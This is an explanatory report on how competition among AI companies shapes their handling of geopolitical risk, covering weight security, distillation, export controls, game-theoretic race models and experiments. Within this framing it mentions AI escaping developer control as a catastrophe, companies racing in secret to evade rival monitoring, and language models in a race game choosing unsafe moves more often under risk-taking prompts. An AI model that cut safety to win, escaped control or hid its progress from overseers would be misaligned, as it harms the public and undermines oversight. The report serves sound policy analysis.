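# Competition between AI companies and their incentives to manage geopolitical risk

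## What AI companies compete for and what geopolitical risk asks of them

The companies that build the most capable AI models sell them to customers around the world, and governments see these models as a source of military and economic strength. When such a company chooses its customers, protects its technology or signs a contract with an army, it affects relations between states as well as its own finances. A geopolitical risk practice is any measure a company takes to stop states from stealing its technology, misusing it or fighting over it. These measures cost money and sometimes drive customers away, and a competitor that doesn't take them avoids the expense.

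A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), counts only the United States and China as major players. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, with Gemini; Meta, with Llama; and xAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that makes Grok. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models, Moonshot AI with Kimi, and Z.ai.

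Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and charge for access, while many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. The best open-weight models trail the best closed American models by only 4.4 months, according to a Mozilla report cited in Mint's *America versus China*.

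### Customers, computing power, money and people

Revenue can shift between the leaders within months. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), though the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the gap is approximate. OpenAI had been regaining ground with new models and aggressive price cuts, but its latest model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*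 (2026).

Customers can move this fast because little ties them to one product. Furman contrasts the market with social networking, where people had to be on Facebook if their friends were. He says someone who uses Claude loses nothing when a colleague prefers ChatGPT, and switching has so far been easy. A company that spends another two months on safety tests could therefore lose customers to a competitor.

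The companies have committed to buying computing power years ahead. According to The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026), Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly over the seventeen quarters from October 2026, that $447.5 billion is about $26 billion a quarter, or about one and a half times Anthropic's revenue in its best quarter so far. OpenAI, which has less revenue, has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Both companies need to keep growing to pay these bills, which makes any pause in selling new models expensive.

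Investors cover much of the difference for now. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It was the largest share offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 and recently cut back its latest funding round. Some of the capital is foreign. The Emirati investment company MGX took part in two of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2026.

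Experienced staff are scarcer than money. *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*, an article by 이 in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, quotes a recruiter who thinks that 1,000 people in the world, or 2,000 at most, can build a large general-purpose model and bring it into use. In 2025 Meta offered one of them, the head of Apple's model team, more than $200 million over several years. Some of what these people know isn't in any paper or code, such as which training data a team discarded and which experiments failed.

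Computing power also helps companies keep researchers. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, it cut the computing allocation of one of his teams in favour of another project, and Shazeer left for OpenAI, according to Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

Finally, the companies want government support. In a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House on defence investment and the AI race, Bego (2026) calls the growing closeness between AI companies and national security agencies "patriotic tech". OpenAI and Anthropic have both pursued contracts with the US Department of Defense and allied defence ministries, and both present their work as support for American objectives. Governments also decide who may buy advanced chips, and Bego expects that strategic rivalry could pressure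 them to prop up the AI market if investors lose patience.

### Two meanings of "AI arms race"

People use the phrase "AI arms race" for two things. One is the competition between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for customers, capital and staff. The other is the rivalry between states, especially the United States and China, for the military and economic advantages of AI.

Public debate easily conflates competition between AI companies with competition between countries. When DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released a model in late January 2025, politicians took one company's product as evidence about national standing. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder (2026) recount the episode in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* and ask how real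 the race is.

The Pentagon has since adopted the phrase "the AI arms race". A memorandum signed by the Secretary of Defense in January 2026 uses it in passing, in a sentence about system architecture. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) objects that such a sentence assumes an arms race exists when this should have been shown. President Trump expressed the same idea when he rejected calls to slow AI development, saying "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports his remark alongside the case for slower development.

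Critics of the phrase "AI arms race" say that it misdescribes a technology with mostly civilian uses. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) compares AI with electricity and telecommunications, general-purpose technologies that raise growth wherever people adopt them, so one country's gain need not be another's loss. It argues that the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum game because they compete for shares of one market, but that it is a mistake to view nations the same way. The essay considers the metaphor harmful for countries other than the United States and China because it turns AI policy into a choice of sides. It suggests that those countries would do better to find out where they depend on foreign chips, data and models, and to reduce that dependence where they can.

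Furman takes a similar view of the economy, saying that the race has no finish line and that most users can get by with a model well short of the best. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work." The objection therefore holds for most of what the companies sell and fails for a smaller part, but the same model serves both. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a foreign intelligence service.

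Companies also hold an unusual position in this rivalry. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts AI with nuclear energy. The US government built the atomic bomb first, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way for private power plants a decade later. Private companies have led AI development from the early stages, while researchers are still discovering the technology's capabilities and dangers. Companies therefore mostly decide for themselves how to guard against misuse.

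### The practices

Six kinds of decision matter most.

- Securing weights. A company tries to prevent anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, from copying the file that makes up its model. It can, for instance, cap the rate at which data leaves the servers that store the weights, so that a thief would need days to copy them and staff would have time to notice. (The research organisation RAND grades such protection on a scale from SL1, for amateur attackers, to SL5, for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.)
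- Detecting copying and state misuse. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of another, a technique called distillation. Hundreds of new accounts that send systematically varied questions around the clock are a typical warning sign. Companies also look for government-backed hackers among their users, and they have found some: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that companies' own security analyses point to state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.
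- Screening customers and countries. A developer can ask a new business customer who owns it, and turn the customer away if the owner sits in a country that the developer does not serve. Open-weight models rule this practice out, since a developer cannot choose who downloads a public file.
- Limiting military uses. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use, a dispute that Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions among the company's controversies. Bego cites it as a warning to other companies about close ties with the military.
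- Complying with chip controls. Export controls are government limits on selling technology, here mainly AI chips, to certain countries. A chip seller that receives a large order from a newly founded trading company in a third country has to find out whether the chips will stay there. Sellers have reason to dislike the rules. As chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang warned that strict American restrictions could alienate developers abroad, according to Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?*.
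- Holding back or slowing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of zero-day exploits, which are ways into software through flaws its makers do not yet know about, and withheld the model from public release. Many developers say in a safety framework, a published policy on risks and safeguards, when they would take such a step.

### Who pays and who benefits

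An externality is a harm or benefit that one person's choice has for others. In an apartment building with a shared front door, a resident who props the door open while carrying in groceries saves a minute but exposes every flat to burglars. A resident who pays for a better lock protects all the neighbours, even though they paid nothing. Left to themselves, residents will prop the door open too often and spend too little on locks.

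The same arithmetic applies to a company's precautions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better protection of its weights costs a developer $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by a foreign state from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that a theft would do $2 billion of damage, of which $400 million is the developer's lost business and the rest falls on others, such as victims of cyberattacks carried out with the stolen model. The protection then prevents 8% of $2 billion, or $160 million, of expected damage a year, more than three times what it costs. But the developer's own share of that is only 8% of $400 million, or $32 million, so a developer that counts only its own losses will not buy the protection.

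Small changes can reverse the decision. If better security attracts cautious business customers who add $20 million a year in profit, the developer gains $52 million and buys the protection. If a rival skips the expense and uses the savings to undercut the developer's prices, the case for buying it weakens again.

A company's incentive to adopt a practice therefore depends partly on whether the company that pays for it also benefits. Bengio and colleagues expect weak incentives where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, since the company responsible may never bear the losses. A developer loses directly when its model is stolen, but may lose very little when its model helps one government attack another. Incentives can also depend on competitors. A company that refuses a suspicious customer is certain to lose the sale, but the refusal protects nobody if the customer opens an account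 with a rival.

With the Mythos decision, Anthropic gave up sales, and much of the benefit went to everyone who runs the vulnerable software, including its competitors. But a company can also gain from caution in less obvious ways. Analysts at the financial data company PitchBook, quoted in Mint, describe the AI companies' calls for safety as "tactical market strategies" and argue that outside audits and slower development would raise barriers for open-weight startups that cannot afford to comply. If they are right, some of the benefit of such rules would go to the large companies that ask for them, though that is little evidence for or against the rules themselves.

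As AI companies respond to each other, competition may push them to weaken their safeguards, which is called a race to the bottom, or to strengthen them, which is called a race to the top. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and that countries face a similar choice when they believe other countries are taking fewer precautions. A race to the top can happen, for instance, because large customers come to expect what the most careful supplier offers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed to something like this on the day of the share listing when, as Moran reports, he described the goal as a better industry whether or not Anthropic is ahead.

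On the same day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a unilateral commitment, a promise that a company makes whatever its competitors do. If Anthropic has to delay a model to keep it, the company will still pay for its computing contracts while customers are free to try another company's model. Under a common rule, which limits every competitor at once, Anthropic would still have to pay for computing, but its rivals would not gain a head start.

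## How economic models connect competition to safety

Whether a company gains or loses by slowing down depends on what its rivals do. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for every company. If all companies rush, each may be right that it would only lose customers by slowing down alone, even though they would all do better by slowing down together.

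Most of these models concern catastrophes that result from building powerful AI too quickly, such as a system escaping its developer's control, rather than theft or misuse by states. They are still relevant to managing geopolitical risk, because that work also slows a company down and partly benefits others.

### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, set by luck, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.5 has an even chance of causing one. Each team values a disaster at 0 and its own safe victory at 1. The value it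 places on a rival's safe victory depends on the enmity between the teams, and at full enmity that value is 0, the same as for a disaster.

Suppose enmity is at its maximum, skill is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and no team knows any team's skill, including its own. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of 1/2 when there are two teams and 1/3 when there are three, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team benefits from extra safety only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams, but the extra safety slows it down just as much. The danger is smaller when skill varies more. If skill ranges from 0 to 3, two teams both choose full safety, because being slightly less cautious would rarely change who wins.

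The race is more dangerous when the teams know each other's skill. The best team can then be only as safe as its lead over the second team allows, because if it were more careful, the second team could cut its own safety and overtake. With two teams the lead averages 1/3, so the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams don't know each other's skill. With three teams it is 75%, compared with 67%. Teams that don't know where they stand keep some caution even when the race happens to be close, while teams that know they are level keep none.

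*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a paper on agreements to share exceptional AI profits, states the model's main lesson: each racer can rationally cut safety to win, even though this makes it likely that a disaster will leave no winner.

Armstrong and colleagues take the number of teams as given, but in practice the cost of racing keeps most potential competitors out. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2019) model a winner-takes-all contest in which every player must pay for research, and conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part. This conclusion fits the size of the computing contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed.

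### What one more month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how fast a few competing companies would develop AI and how much a common rule would slow them. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, and each company chooses a fixed share for research on stronger models that it keeps for the whole period.

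Stronger models are more dangerous, but safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model safer. The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe if none has happened yet, and a year of safety research cuts it by nearly two thirds at each later stage. A company that moves slowly therefore reaches each stage better prepared, but it also spends more time there.

A catastrophe at any one company destroys every company's business. If none occurs, every company keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. In the main example, the prize is worth three times one company's ordinary business. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers can still switch to a later model.

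If one of three evenly matched companies waits another month, it receives its profits later, which costs 0.25% of their value at the discount rate Gan assumes. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, from 33.3% to 31.7%. If its ordinary business is worth 1 and the prize 3, its expected value before the delay is 2 (1 plus a third of 3), and the lower chance reduces that by about 2.5%. In total, the delay costs the company about 2.75% of its expected value.

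In return, the catastrophe becomes less likely. But a company that waits alone removes only its own third of the industry's hazard. For the delay to be worth 2.75% to that company, a month of delay by all three would have to cut the hazard by three times as much, or about 8.3%. Gan calls this figure the hurdle and gives a general formula for it:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of companies, here 3.
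- r is the discount rate, here 0.25% a month. The formula multiplies it by N because a company that waits alone bears the whole cost of its own delay but removes only one Nth of the hazard.
- κ (kappa) measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. At 0.075, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5.
- N − 1 is the number of rivals from which the company can take the prize.
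- π is the prize's share of the value of the whole industry. With a prize of 3 and three ordinary businesses worth 1 each, it is 0.5.

The first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3%.

Under a common rule, all three companies wait together, so their odds of winning the prize stay the same and the month of delay removes hazard at every company at once. The only remaining cost is that profit comes later, so the hurdle for accepting the delay is 0.25%. Without the rule, racing companies will accept a month of delay only if it does 33 times as much good.

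In the main example, each cut in research makes the next month of delay less valuable. Companies slow down until that value has fallen to their hurdle, and a high hurdle stops them early. These are the results that Gan calculates:

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
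| Three companies race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four companies race | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize goes to one at random | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With four companies, all resources not devoted to safety go to research, and adding a fifth company changes nothing. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each additional company adds its own full hazard, companies may do less research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one company to five.

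The common rule in the table is extreme: it nearly stops research and leaves the remaining progress to growth in computing power, which doubles every six months in the model. It also maximizes the companies' joint profits, though that calculation leaves out what customers gain from better models. A more realistic agreement, which could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most twelve months, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

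### One careful company, or no secrets

If one of the three companies adopts the common rule's pace alone, its two rivals slow only from 50% research to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one company achieves a similar share. If one company goes down to 10% research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common limit of 10%.

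Gan's payoff formula implies that the careful company loses about a fifth of its expected value, because it almost certainly gives up the prize. Each rival's expected value more than doubles, because the danger is lower and it has one fewer competitor to beat.

When one of two or more evenly matched companies slows down a little, its rivals may not follow. With two companies, the other slows down whatever the size of the prize. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times as much as an ordinary business, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times as much. Below these thresholds, they speed up.

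Gan also considers a world without secrets, in which every company immediately publishes its findings on capabilities. All companies then work from the same frontier, so extra research no longer improves any one company's chance of winning the prize. Extra research still speeds up every company's progress and adds to a hazard they all share, so a company that weighs the two faces the same trade-off as the whole industry. The companies therefore slow to the pace the common rule would set, even though no such rule is in place. Real open releases fall short of this. A company that publishes late has a head start until it does, and research that stays private gives companies a reason to race again.

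Competition also reduces the benefit of safety work. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. The danger would fall only from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

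### How far to trust the numbers

The 75% chance of catastrophe is an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats as the upper end of a range. With 25% instead, the companies still race faster than is good for them, but by a smaller margin. The hurdle for three racing companies drops from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

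Gan also assumed the strength of the contest, κ, indirectly rather than measuring it, by supposing that racing companies would put half their computing power into research and choosing the κ that makes this an equilibrium. The 7.5% therefore shows how strongly companies would have to care about being first if they raced at that speed despite that much danger. It is not evidence that real companies care that much. When the full-speed danger is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would push companies past the assumed speed.

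Whether the contest or the sharing of the hazard does more harm depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the danger from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each company first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the danger falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard gives every reward for speed three times as much weight as it would if it counted all of it. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main example and 44% when the full-speed danger is 25%.

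The formula is more useful than the percentages because it separates the reward for beating rivals from the harm a company doesn't pay for, and a government could act on either.

### When two companies can pace each other

In Gan's model, companies choose their speed only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two companies can change speed at any time and respond to what they see. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that is slower than the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

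A company races when it develops at top speed. The two companies pace when they advance at the same speed as safety knowledge. Each company's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α (alpha), and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, at a smaller rate β (beta). In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed.

If both companies pace instead of racing, each gives up half of its speed, which costs it half of α, or 1. Its rival also slows, which saves it half of β, or 0.5, so the net cost is 0.5. Joint pacing therefore pays each company more than joint racing whenever the effective hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's measure of the danger of racing, is above 0.5. In their example the hazard is 0.9, and for every unit of current profit, joint pacing is worth 0.400 to each company, compared with 0.345 for joint racing.

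That doesn't tell us what the companies will do. A company that slows down while its rival races on gives up half of α and saves nothing, so its cost is 0.5 × 2, or 1. As long as the danger is below 1, the best answer to a rival that always races is to race. This gives three cases:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- From 0.5 to 1, both are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

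At a danger of 0.9, the companies are in the middle range, where both would rather pace but can still get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a company with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by never slowing down, so the attempt is a mistake. If the rival had also been willing to slow down after catching up, the leader would have gained from the attempt. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, and a believable threat to race after any breach can hold both to the slower pace.

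Faster progress on safety also helps, mainly because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant danger of 0.9 would rule out racing. A more patient leader is also more inclined to pace. But pacing has to start before safety knowledge falls far behind. After that, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth while the danger continued.

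All of this assumes that each company can see the other's progress, but companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival knows nothing about it. A company can then race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

In the middle range, pacing lasts only if there is a short delay before a rival discovers secret racing. With a constant danger of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a secret racer 0.382 if the rival finds out after 0.3 units of the model's time, less than the 0.400 from honest pacing. If the rival finds out only after a full unit, the secret racer gets 0.410, and pacing breaks down. The break-even delay is about 0.6 units. Below the lower cutoff, companies will not pace even if the delay is short, and above the upper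 cutoff they can pace however long the delay is.

### When a promise to go slower pays

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. If more companies share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed and the risk rises. In Armstrong's model, too, having more teams makes caution less worthwhile for each team.

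Once the number of companies in the market passes a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every company would lose 100 in a catastrophe, including those that had dropped out of the race, and that the winner would gain 100. If a company stays out, the others race anyway and the chance of catastrophe is 60%, so it expects to lose 60. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 65%, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. It then expects to lose 65 and gain about 9, a net loss of about 56. The company therefore expects to lose less by joining than by staying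 out.

Extra resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the same critical size. In a small industry, companies may put enough of the extra money or computing power into safety to lower the risk, so limiting computing power could raise it. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of companies with support for those that remain.

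Promises look more effective in this paper than in Gan's. According to the Harris School, a company that convincingly commits to more safety and less speed should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave every company better off. The promise has to be credible because rivals have no reason to adjust to a plan they expect the company to drop.

A company benefits from promising to slow down if the fall in risk is worth more to it than the lost chance of winning. For example, if two evenly matched companies compete for a prize of 100 and face a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would leave both with nothing, each has expected winnings of 30 (100 × 50% × 60%). If one company commits to slowing down and its rival slows down too, the company's chance of winning might fall to 45% and the chance of catastrophe to 30%, which raises its expected winnings to 31.5. If the rival doesn't slow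 down, the company's chance of winning might fall to 40% and the chance of catastrophe only to 36%, which lowers its expected winnings to 25.6. The rival gains in both cases, and when both slow down it gains more than the company that made the promise.

The two papers do not contradict each other. In Gan's example, a company that almost stops its research loses more than it gains, because its rivals respond too little. A modest promise is more likely to succeed when the company has few rivals.

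The economist Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies asking for regulation need not be acting out of public spirit, because common limits reduce the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. They may also want to keep smaller competitors out, as PitchBook's analysts suspect.

### Who suffers, who pays for safety and who can see what

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from how they treat the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that it threatens both sides alike, so it cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, and greater danger does not slow the race. The only remaining motive is the fear of coming second, which the paper treats as losing military, political and economic independence.

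In Gan's model, greater danger slows the companies because each can lower the risk a little by doing less research. The effect is stronger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the danger depends only on the most advanced company. If the leader slows to the pace of safety knowledge early enough, there is no danger until its rival overtakes it. How much racing a model predicts therefore depends heavily on how much one company's choice can change the chance of disaster.

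A company's own defences largely determine whether a foreign intelligence service can steal its model weights, whatever its competitors do, so the danger doesn't cancel out. But most of the damage from a theft falls on others, as in the earlier example. Gan finds a danger of 33% instead of 75% when companies count all the hazard they add. This suggests that making a company pay for more of the damage could change its behaviour considerably, even if competition stayed as fierce.

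No company in these models gains customers by being careful. Fudenberg and Koh assume that profits depend only on capability, and Gan leaves customer revenue out of the companies' goals. Suppose an extra month of testing raised a company's value by 1% because cautious buyers preferred its product. The month would then cost the company 1.75% instead of 2.75%, and Gan's hurdle for three companies would fall from about 8.3% to about 5.3%, close to the figure for two companies. If the gain reached 2.75%, waiting would cost nothing and the hurdle would disappear. The case for a race to the top therefore depends on how much buyers will pay for caution compared with what the company loses by being late.

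The models seem to disagree most about openness. Knowing about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model but safer in Fudenberg and Koh's. This is because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety only once, so when they learn that the race is close, they can respond only by cutting corners on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond later, so a company that knows its rival is watching has less to gain from cheating.

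Companies can also learn from what happens to their rivals' products. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a company may also wait for others to release first so it can learn from the results, and competition then delays AI longer than would be best for the companies' joint profits.

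Publication gives rivals the technology itself, which is why it ends the race between companies in Gan's model. But the published findings would also reach foreign developers, an effect Gan leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an outside evaluator work inside the company and track its unreleased models. This remedy is more useful to a company worried about foreign states, because the evaluator could tell competitors how far the company has got without showing them how to catch up.

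## What experiments and other industries show about competition and safety

The models in the previous section assume that companies work out their best move and then make it. Experiments can test whether people in a race behave that way, and records from older industries show how competition affected safety over years.

### People racing in pairs

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers act as two companies racing for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

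In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took their company forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took it forward 1.5 steps. An unsafe move also earned more points in that round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

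A winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Tied players faced the same risk. Losers faced none and kept the few points they had earned.

In a nine-round race, which is the average length, two players who always move safely get 59 points each. Two who always move unsafely can expect about 61 points each if the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. At the two higher risk levels, both do much better if both play safely. But each still has a reason to make one unsafe move, because against a rival who makes none, that move wins the whole prize and carries at most a 10% risk of a setback.

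Participants chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later. The gap of 8 percentage points between that group and the others is about a third of a standard deviation. Some of it may come from who took part, because 67 of the 97 players at 10% were from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 at 60%. The gap isn't statistically significant in analyses that adjust for nationality, age and sex.

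Personal attitudes to risk had no detectable effect either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who picked riskier gambles were slightly less likely to move unsafely, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The rival's previous move mattered most. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this difference may come from pairs who were reckless from the start. For players who had just moved safely, the odds were 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe move in the main analysis. They were 1.3 times as high in an analysis that allows for each pair's general tendency to choose unsafe moves, a result that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

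The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just moved safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe move by about 26%. That result is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Among players who had just moved unsafely, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders more inclined to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned to test the effects of position or of the rival's last move, so both effects need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

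### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported how seven language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 56% for people. Google's three Gemini models moved unsafely most often, at 73% to 83%.

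A model whose average was close to the human average didn't necessarily play like a person. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play, people used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but GPT-5-nano responded more to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded more to the level of risk.

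The instructions could change whether a model moved unsafely more often when it was last or when it was leading. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano moved unsafely 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it moved unsafely 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it was leading.

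It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the seven models.

### What the games can tell us about companies

The human experiment shows that rivalry can make people take risks even when they would bear the whole loss themselves. People were also more careful after the other player made a safe move, which gives some support to the idea that a company's restraint can spread to its rival. Theory alone would have predicted this behaviour poorly. Pham and colleagues cite a model in which players copy whatever earns more, and it predicts unsafe play 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, but people's behaviour barely changed across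 those levels.

But the 56% isn't a forecast for any company. Participants had two minutes for each decision, couldn't talk to each other and played for a few pounds, whereas a company takes months, consults lawyers and has a reputation to lose. The game also has no customers or regulator, and a setback hurts only the player who caused it. The results for language models are even weaker evidence about companies, unless companies start to let the models make such decisions.

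### Car inspectors who compete for drivers

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and licenses private garages to do the tests at a fixed price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Stations have a reason to be lenient, because owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Most stations also do repairs, which can bring in thousands of dollars a year from one car.

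Bennett and colleagues counted the competitors within 0.2 miles of each station, then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars fail, this means roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed. The first competitor had about three times as large an effect.

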